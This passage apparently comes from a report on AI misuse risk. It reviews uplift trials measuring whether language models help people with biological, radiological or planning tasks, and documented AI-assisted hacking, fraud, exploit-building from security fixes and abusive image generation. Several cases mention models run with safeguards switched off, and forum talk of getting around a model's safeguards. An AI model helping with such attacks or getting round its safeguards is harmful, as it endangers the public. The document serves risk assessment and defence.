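But the people who defend against viruses need the same data. Maiwald and colleagues' filter made it harder to predict how mutations change a viral protein, and those predictions also help vaccine researchers prepare for new variants. A similar dispute arose in December 2011, when a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies of how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Many scientists objected that health workers needed to know which mutations to look for in infected birds. Nobody had a practical way to give the details only to people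 with a good reason to see them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after the researchers revised their papers, and both journals published them that year.

Controlled access can work at large scale. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, requires users to register and accept its terms, and scientists around the world relied on it during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some later complained that it had suspended their access without a clear explanation. Slow or unpredictable decisions about access would do the most damage during an outbreak, when researchers need data within days. They would also be hardest on small laboratories, especially in poorer countries, because those laboratories have few staff to handle applications.

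## Whether AI helps people cause biological harm

General AI models now answer hard written questions about laboratory biology better than most specialists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Anthropic found that its Claude models went from below expert level on a virology test to comfortably above it within a year. But causing an epidemic requires producing a working pathogen, and a good answer only helps a person who can carry it out, so researchers have started testing people as well as models.

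### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have similar skill and motivation on average. Ideally, the graders don't know who had AI.

The comparison group has the internet because a wrongdoer without AI would have it too. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed at a task with no help, 30 per cent with the internet, and 33 per cent with the internet and AI. AI then improves the success rate by a tenth, from 30 to 33 per cent. Comparing the AI group with people who had no help would suggest that AI more than triples the success rate, although most of that increase came from the internet.

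Researchers report the result in two ways that are easy to mix up:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

odds ratio = odds of success with AI ÷ odds of success without AI

The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. If AI raises success from 50 to 80 per cent, the risk ratio is 1.6 but the odds ratio is 4. The two ratios are close only when success is rare both with and without AI.

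Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the trials use harmless laboratory tasks, written questions or plans on paper. Many also use models with their safeguards switched off, so their results apply better to open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove, than to the services that companies sell.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial in a real laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI, and Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet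 group. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but almost no instructions. Each task had a goal, and participants had to find their own method and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The internet group could read online forums but not post on them.

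The tasks were harmless stand-ins for skills that virus work requires. Three of them formed a core sequence, and the main measure was whether a person completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Living cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
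| DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row reflects four successes with AI and five without, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

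Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. They estimated that AI multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.32 (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 2.35) and success on a typical new task of the same kind by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that AI helps with such a task was about 85 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it suggests that AI gave a modest benefit and that a tripling of success is unlikely.

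AI helped most with the living cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without. That difference is statistically significant, but with several comparisons, one could easily be significant by chance. The AI group also got further on tasks that it didn't finish, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

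Success seems to have been concentrated in a few people. If success with the DNA and success with the virus were unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did with AI and five did without it. Some novices were probably much better at laboratory work than others, or more persistent, whatever tools they had. The average across all novices may therefore be a poor guide to the most capable ones, who matter most for the risk.

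### Why AI helped much more on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when they worked entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. In the study, 57 novices were given questions and programming tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, for example, novices with AI scored 41 per cent, novices with only the internet scored 10 per cent, and experts without AI scored 31 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better than they were.

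In the study, AI made novices roughly 3.4 times more accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The headline figure of 4.16 times is higher because it is an odds ratio. Even 3.4 is a much larger effect than the 1.42 from the laboratory.

The type of task probably explains most of the difference. A model can answer a written question without help, so a novice can copy the answer, though the novices often made the models' answers worse. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent, and novices using them scored 25. Copying doesn't work in a laboratory, where people need steady hands and have to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call these skills tacit knowledge, because people learn them by practice and struggle to put them into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI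 model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

Hands-on skill explains only part of the result. Hong and colleagues expected the task with living cells to be hard because it requires so much tacit knowledge, yet over half of the internet group succeeded. Far fewer people completed the DNA task, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. AI models often got these wrong. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better models could remove such errors even if the novices were no more skilful.

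Novices also used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have commented on their cells or equipment from one. But people who used AI more did no better with the cells than people who used it less, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers that a novice might follow for days before the experiment fails.

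AI made no clear difference on one set of computer tasks. The novices had been given the scientific paper that the tasks were based on, and they scored 58 per cent without AI and 53 per cent with it. This suggests that much of AI's value lies in finding the right information. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

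A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a more favourable result for AI in a real laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would turn up about a quarter of the time. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, and the paper's totals for the internet group's second attempt are inconsistent. The researchers switched to o1 after an earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, and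 the switch seemed to solve the problem.

Automation may reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote working instructions for a laboratory robot. The user would still need the robot, the materials and a way to check whether the result was right.

### Trials of written plans

Several AI companies have tested whether their models help people write plans for a biological attack. These tests cover more of the steps needed for an attack than the laboratory tasks do, including obtaining materials. But experts have to score the plans by judgement, because nobody carries them out.

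In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had only basic internet resources and others also had Claude without its safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists uplifts of 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues say the trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. The groups were very small, and a plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work. Gupta and colleagues also list an eight-person laboratory pilot in which Anthropic found no evidence of uplift.

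Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning trial at Amazon and published it in July 2026. The trial had 527 participants, 139 of whom worked on biology. These 139 had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had no biology degree. They planned for an imaginary lone attacker with $7,500, far less than a small developer might have. One group worked without AI, another used it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI.

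The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and worth at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Uplift in biology did not meet this standard on any measure. Uplift for radiological weapons did, so the method could detect uplift. Amazon added safeguards before releasing the model. But a standard this strict could miss a smaller benefit. The model also seems to have been weaker in biology than in other subjects. Graders rated its instruction as expert-level in 19 per cent of the biology cases, compared with 68 per cent of the radiological ones. The result may not apply to a model that is better at biology.

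Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, both open-weight models. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total.

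The trial compared two models but had no group with only the internet, so it cannot establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. The single high score also deserves more attention than the median of zero. If one novice in ten gets that far with Kimi K3, many people could do it, but with only ten users the true share could be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. A larger trial with an internet-only group would help show whether that person was unusually able, lucky or well served by the model.

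### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core sequence. They surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts were:

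| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated novices. They had perhaps forgotten how hard the work was to learn. But they expected AI to raise success by only about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate, whereas the superforecasters expected success to double. The comparison is rough because it divides one median by another and rests on 17 people.

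Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

They then considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. That fivefold uplift raised the median risk only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. It makes sense that the risk rose by less than the uplift, because the outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and outbreaks caused by trained scientists or states, none of which depend on novices' abilities.

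Most forecasters expect novices to improve slowly. The median forecast for the AI group, if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, is 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected. But their forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in this trial, so it is unclear whether the new forecasts are too low or too high.

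### Novices, experts and people in between

Some researchers think that trials with novices test the wrong people. Experts can ask better questions and check the answers, so a new AI capability will probably help them first. By the time novices succeed, models may have been helping trained people for years. Past attackers have often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, recruited scientists. The FBI blamed the deadly letter attacks of 2001 in the United States on a government biodefence researcher.

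The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 200 million adults, of whom 200,000 are trained biologists, and one adult in a million would try to cause an epidemic. On average, about 200 of the would-be attackers would be novices and 0.2 would be biologists. A biologist would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same total risk. The real ratio could be that high, because most novices couldn't complete even the harmless tasks in eight weeks. But it could fall quickly if AI made novices much more capable.

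People with some training may be the most worrying group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices. Scientists in neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to use it to work faster and troubleshoot. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience affected how much AI helped with the cells, but all their participants were close to beginners.

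Anthropic has tested more qualified people on paper. The system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes two biology uplift trials by Anthropic. *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the card, says that the participants in Anthropic's uplift trials were PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise. *Section 2*, from the same notes, gives the average number of critical failures in their virology plans:

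| Model the biologists used | Critical failures per plan |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

Plans made with Mythos Preview had about a third fewer critical failures than those made with Opus 4.6, but no participant produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so some of the differences may be chance. In the second trial, which covered a whole catastrophic scenario, the graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out.

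Anthropic's concern grew with its next models. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards can probably help well-resourced attackers significantly. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions says that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in biology.

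*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. This doesn't contradict the Active Site result, because a company may add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, and these models are newer than the ones Active Site tested. The review also urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants.

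Evidence is missing on whether AI helps trained people in a laboratory. Active Site and Los Alamos studied novices, and Anthropic's biologists wrote plans rather than doing laboratory work. METR explains that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success on new research is hard to define. Such trials also need closer supervision, since participants could learn something dangerous.

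### What a small team could do with today's models

A small team can now download models that beat those of mid-2025 on at least some biology tests. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models a molecular biology test on which the standalone models in Zhang and colleagues' study had scored 49 per cent. Seven scored higher, and Kimi K3 scored highest at 59 per cent. On a test about human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48 and 61 per cent, above the expert reference score of 31 per cent. The two studies may not have used identical questions.

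These scores make the Active Site trial less reassuring than it was in 2025. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the DNA task, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. But the trial is also a reason not to read too much into the scores, because the mid-2025 models gave novices only modest help in the laboratory even though they already beat experts on written tests.

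The trial differed from a real attempt in some ways that made success easier and in others that made it harder. Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, so participants never had to obtain supplies or set up equipment. They also did not have to combine the separate tasks into one complete project. A real attacker would also have to avoid attracting attention. These differences would make success less likely than the trial suggests.

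Unlike the participants, a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. It could fine-tune an open-weight model on biology or add specialised biological models. With about $1 million, it could also hire someone who already has the laboratory skills. The average novice is therefore a reasonable model for a lone amateur but a poor one for a funded team.

A more useful trial for judging small teams would recruit people with a degree in biology, give them a current open-weight model without safeguards, and compare their laboratory work with that of similar people who have only the internet. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial as models improve and could extend the method to groups such as PhD students.

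## Cyberattacks, fraud and abusive images made with cheap models

Growing a virus takes weeks of laboratory work, and most of the novices in Active Site's trial failed even with materials and equipment provided. Fraud, hacking and image abuse are much easier to practise. The attacker works on a computer, often learns within hours whether something worked, and can try again for almost nothing. People without technical skill can also copy a program that someone more skilled has written, and it will work much the same for them.

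Cheap repetition makes some crimes profitable that used to waste the criminal's time. The average profit from one attempt is:

profit = p × v − c

Here p is the chance that the attempt works, v is what the criminal gains if it does, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose one scam message in 10,000 earns $500, an average of 5 cents per message. A person who takes five minutes to write each message and values that time at $12 an hour spends $1 to gain 5 cents. A mid-sized open-weight model can write a 500-token message for about 0.03 cents, based on Ornn's estimate of 64 cents per million tokens. A million messages would then cost $320 to write and bring in about $50,000.

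Real fraud is less profitable than this, because the fraudster also has to find addresses, get past spam filters and collect the money without getting caught. But writing the messages used to be a large part of the work, and it now costs almost nothing.

### What RAND's simulations measured

*Small models, big threats*, by Prateek Puri of RAND, estimates how much computing power several digital crimes would take. It covers models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware.

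Puri first measured how fast small models were improving, using a Hugging Face leaderboard that had scored over 5,000 open models on six tests of reasoning, science, mathematics and following instructions. For each average score, Puri took the models that had beaten it by a given date and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. A fall from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion, for example, cuts the memory needed at 16 bits per parameter from 140 gigabytes to 14, so a score that used to require two data-centre chips could be reached on a gaming card.

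A score of 35 per cent was modest, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52 per cent. Puri also accepts that developers may have trained some models to do well on these tests. But Puri consulted many of the paper's online sources in May 2025, so today's small models are probably much better than the ones in the study.

The second part of the study simulates four campaigns, each based on a real case:

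| Campaign | Real case | Simulated output | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent emails to staff | Ubiquiti, a network equipment company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
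| Phone fraud in a cloned voice | Scams reported in 2023 | One spoken reply | 1 to 2 seconds |

Puri split each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech, then measured the processing and memory traffic each piece took on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. The simulations varied the number of pieces, their length and the size of the model, because generating thousands of emails takes more computing than generating one, and a live conversation needs fast replies. Puri then widened the resulting ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for anything the simulations had missed.

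For every campaign, a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of the range. Ten V100s could handle even the most demanding versions, and Puri says a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars.

This is less surprising given the amount of text. The largest email campaign in the simulation has 25,000 emails of 500 tokens each, or 12.5 million tokens. Generating them costs $8 at Ornn's price. Even with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model than any Puri considered, it would cost $125.

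Puri also found that many lawful uses of AI take more computing power than the crimes. A criminal could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the computing power that AlphaFold needs to predict the structures of 559 proteins. A limit on computing power low enough to prevent the crimes would therefore also stop ordinary research.

The paper's claim that this is true of every lawful use it examined seems too strong. It puts a day's transcription at a 20-seat call centre at no more than 10^14 operations. But at roughly two operations per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 4×10^16 operations to write 10,000 emails of 300 tokens. The argument still holds for the protein research, which is enough to make a low limit impractical.

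### What the simulations leave out

The simulations estimate how much computing power a campaign needs, not whether it would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already controls some of the company's email accounts, and gaining that control may be the hardest part. The voice simulation leaves out the work of training a model on a particular person's voice, though some scams don't need that step.

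The real cases also show that criminals could do some of this before modern AI existed. In 2015, attackers stole millions from Ubiquiti by impersonating employees. AI might make such fraud cheaper or more common, but the study doesn't measure by how much. The size of a campaign also isn't a good guide to its effect. The Brexit accounts posted a lot of tweets, but it is much harder to tell if they changed any votes.

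In experiments that Puri cites, people recognised fake faces from a model of under 1 billion parameters about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. They were about as good at recognising fake speech from models as small as 10 million parameters. Language models with 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another study, fraudulent emails written by Claude 3.5 were as persuasive as those written by human experts. Claude 3.5 is a closed model, but Puri notes that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in public ratings. These results suggest that small models can deceive people, although a volunteer judging a recording may behave differently from a parent who gets a distressed phone call.

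It is hard to tell from loss figures how much AI contributed. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in the United States in 2023. Puri says the FBI called generative AI a key driver, but the total includes fraud committed without it. The security company McAfee found that a quarter of the American adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The share who were victims themselves could be much smaller, because many people can know the same victim.

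### Sexual images

The evidence of real harm by small developers is much stronger for sexual images. DeepNude, a "nudify" app from 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It was a variant of pix2pix, a small image model that researchers had published, and it appeared long before anyone could download a model comparable to today's frontier models. According to *Small models, big threats*, people downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies remained online after the original repository closed.

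People now make such tools by fine-tuning more general image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing images of identifiable people. Of these, 96 per cent targeted women, and many of their descriptions signalled that they were meant for making sexual images without consent. Makers often used low-rank adaptation, which can require as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a high-end gaming graphics card. The count covers models, not images or victims, and some of the variants may have had other uses. But it shows that thousands of people with very small budgets, or a smaller number who each made many variants, have done this kind of development.

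The best figures on images of children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives these totals for realistic AI-generated material:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
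| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 |

Videos increased more than 260-fold while the total rose by only about 15 per cent, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. IWF analysts have seen offenders move from images to video, and say several open-source video models released in 2025 became popular with offenders immediately. IWF says these releases may have contributed to the rise, but it doesn't record which model produced each video.

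The AI-generated videos also tend to be more severe than other videos. Under UK law, 65 per cent of them fall into the most serious category, compared with 43 per cent of other videos, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. The number of AI-generated still images has since risen again. IWF identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

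These numbers depend partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them, so they are a poor measure of how much material exists. AI-generated material is still a small part of the problem. IWF dealt with over 300,000 reports of child sexual abuse material in 2025, and fewer than one in 600 contained realistic AI-generated material. But Mediafax's *Mii de imagini generate de AI cu abuzuri asupra copiilor* (2026) says that a British service that removes intimate images had received 420 reports from children about faked or altered sexual images of themselves by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

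Some offenders develop the tools as well as use them. Euronews (2026) reports that IWF researchers saw people on the dark web trading custom models and working on them together. According to IWF's analysts, much of the most realistic material comes from powerful hardware and methods that take months to learn. Yet IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also reports that single applications now let people with no technical expertise produce abusive images. Both can be true because a few skilled people can build tools that many others use.

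Well-funded companies can cause the same kind of harm. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let users make sexualised images of women and minors. In December 2025 the detection company Copyleaks estimated that Grok was producing about one such image a minute without the subject's consent, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). After public criticism, xAI said it was adding restrictions, which it could do because Grok ran on its own service. Nobody can add restrictions to the thousands of model variants that people have already downloaded, though the UK has made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child abuse images.

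### Documented attacks by people with little skill or money

Most documented cases of hacking with AI involve closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described an extortion campaign in which criminals used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. They targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could detect and stop the activity.

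The same Anthropic report describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to develop and sell ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The packages cost $400 to $1,200 on dark web forums, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic thought the seller depended on AI to make working software. If so, this is clearer evidence of uplift than the extortion case, and the buyers needed even less skill than the seller.

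The best-documented case from outside the AI labs comes from Amazon. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used several commercial AI services. A forum summary with the same title, which is weaker evidence than Amazon's account, names Claude and the open-weight DeepSeek. The attacker could have used DeepSeek through a commercial service without running a private copy.

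Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker looked for devices that were open to the internet and had weak passwords without a second login step, and moved on to easier networks when others were better protected, as TechCentral.ie reports. AI let one unskilled attacker, or a small group, try a huge number of devices, but it didn't make them good at breaking into well-protected ones. That is fairly reassuring for companies with sound basic security, but a modest level of ability was enough against the many organisations without it.

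In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from more recent cases, in which Claude was misused between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary (2026), Anthropic found that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. In one case, a group of Chinese undergraduates produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

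A separate Anthropic study looked at 832 accounts it had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI tools, not for their technical skill. But the study covered only accounts with enough detail to analyse, as Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* notes. Anthropic also can't know what these people would have achieved without Claude. Its evidence supports the claim that unskilled people now attempt more advanced attacks. The claim that they have caught up with state hackers goes beyond this evidence, and is hard to reconcile with an attacker who gave up on well-defended networks.

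There is much less evidence about attacks with open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. These discussions show interest, but they don't show that anyone had used the model in an attack. The shortage of cases isn't very reassuring, because Anthropic can search its own records for signs of crime, but nobody keeps such records for a private copy of a downloaded model. Investigators may find the victim and the malicious software without learning which model the attacker used.

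### Attacks built from security fixes

A security fix can help attackers, because the change in the code may reveal the flaw it repairs, and users remain exposed until the update reaches their computers. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used such fixes to build attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to visit a malicious web page.

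Six attacks at that price cost about $6,000, well within the budget of a small criminal group. They were possible even though GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models. The price probably excludes the researchers' work designing the test, some of which a criminal would also need to do.

In the same test, GLM 5.3 could not break into Google's Chrome browser, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). That is 100 times the cost of a successful Firefox attack and a tenth of a small developer's budget. A better model might succeed, but for now the result depends greatly on the target. Epoch AI also warned Mozilla, which fixed a flaw that all six attacks had relied on in its 27 October release of Firefox.

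Closed models had already shown similar abilities. Anthropic found in a test that Claude Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes. Anthropic's publicly available models also built some with their safeguards off. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's estimate that a lone operator could now turn a month of fixes into attacks in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The tests had different goals, so their results don't establish whether GLM 5.3 or Mythos Preview was better. They suggest that software makers can no longer count on the scarcity of experts to protect users who update late. The most direct remedy is to get fixes to users sooner after publishing them, which helps whichever model an attacker uses.

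### Whether defenders are keeping up

Software makers can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla credits both more capable models and its own better methods for directing them and filtering out false reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Smaller software makers may have access to the same models but not the staff to use them this well.

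Industry-wide figures are harder to interpret. The security firm VulnCheck tracks which recorded security flaws attackers exploit. By its count, the number of new flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, and most of the increase came from AI-assisted research. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the share attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

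The share of flaws that are exploited has stayed stable at 1.4 per cent, but the total number of flaws is much larger, so many more are being exploited. With several weeks of 2026 still to go, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited flaws that year, 54 per cent more than the 884 that Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports for 2025. Google's narrower count also rose, from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Google attributes most of the growth to attackers making faster use of flaws that are already public, possibly with AI tools that analyse fixes.

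The share of reported flaws that criminals exploit can also fall while they do as much damage as before, for example if researchers use AI to report 50,000 minor flaws that no criminal cares about. The count also leaves out attacks that need no software flaw, including fraudulent emails and Amazon's case of the 600 firewalls.

Other VulnCheck figures are more favourable to defenders. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for other flaws. About 23 per cent of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 29 per cent in 2025. If attackers had been using AI to find many new flaws before anyone else, that share should have risen. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the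 Wild* (2026) that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

That conclusion is reasonable for the first half of the year, but the months since have been worse. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws by the end of June. Its later count implies more than 850 in the following four and a half months, if both counts follow the same rules. Google recorded 22 attacks in August on flaws that had no fix yet, twice the monthly average for the year. Neither figure shows how many of the attackers used AI, or which models they used.

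Finding flaws is only the first step in defence. Aspen Digital (2026) argues that AI has greatly sped up discovery without a matching increase in repairs. According to Epoch AI (2026), major organisations published around 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Each usually requires an update that somebody has to test and install. That month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines. It now tells organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and machines that anyone can reach from the internet.

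Attackers are getting faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck says it has fallen further since. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that supermarkets use to control refrigeration, and one of its decoy machines recorded an attack an hour and 40 minutes later, according to Clubic. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes for the device in March, so supermarkets that still use it have to take it off the internet or replace it.

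## Whether releasing model weights adds to the danger

Three quantities determine how much total harm follows when a model helps individual wrongdoers:

expected harm = people who try × chance of success × damage per success

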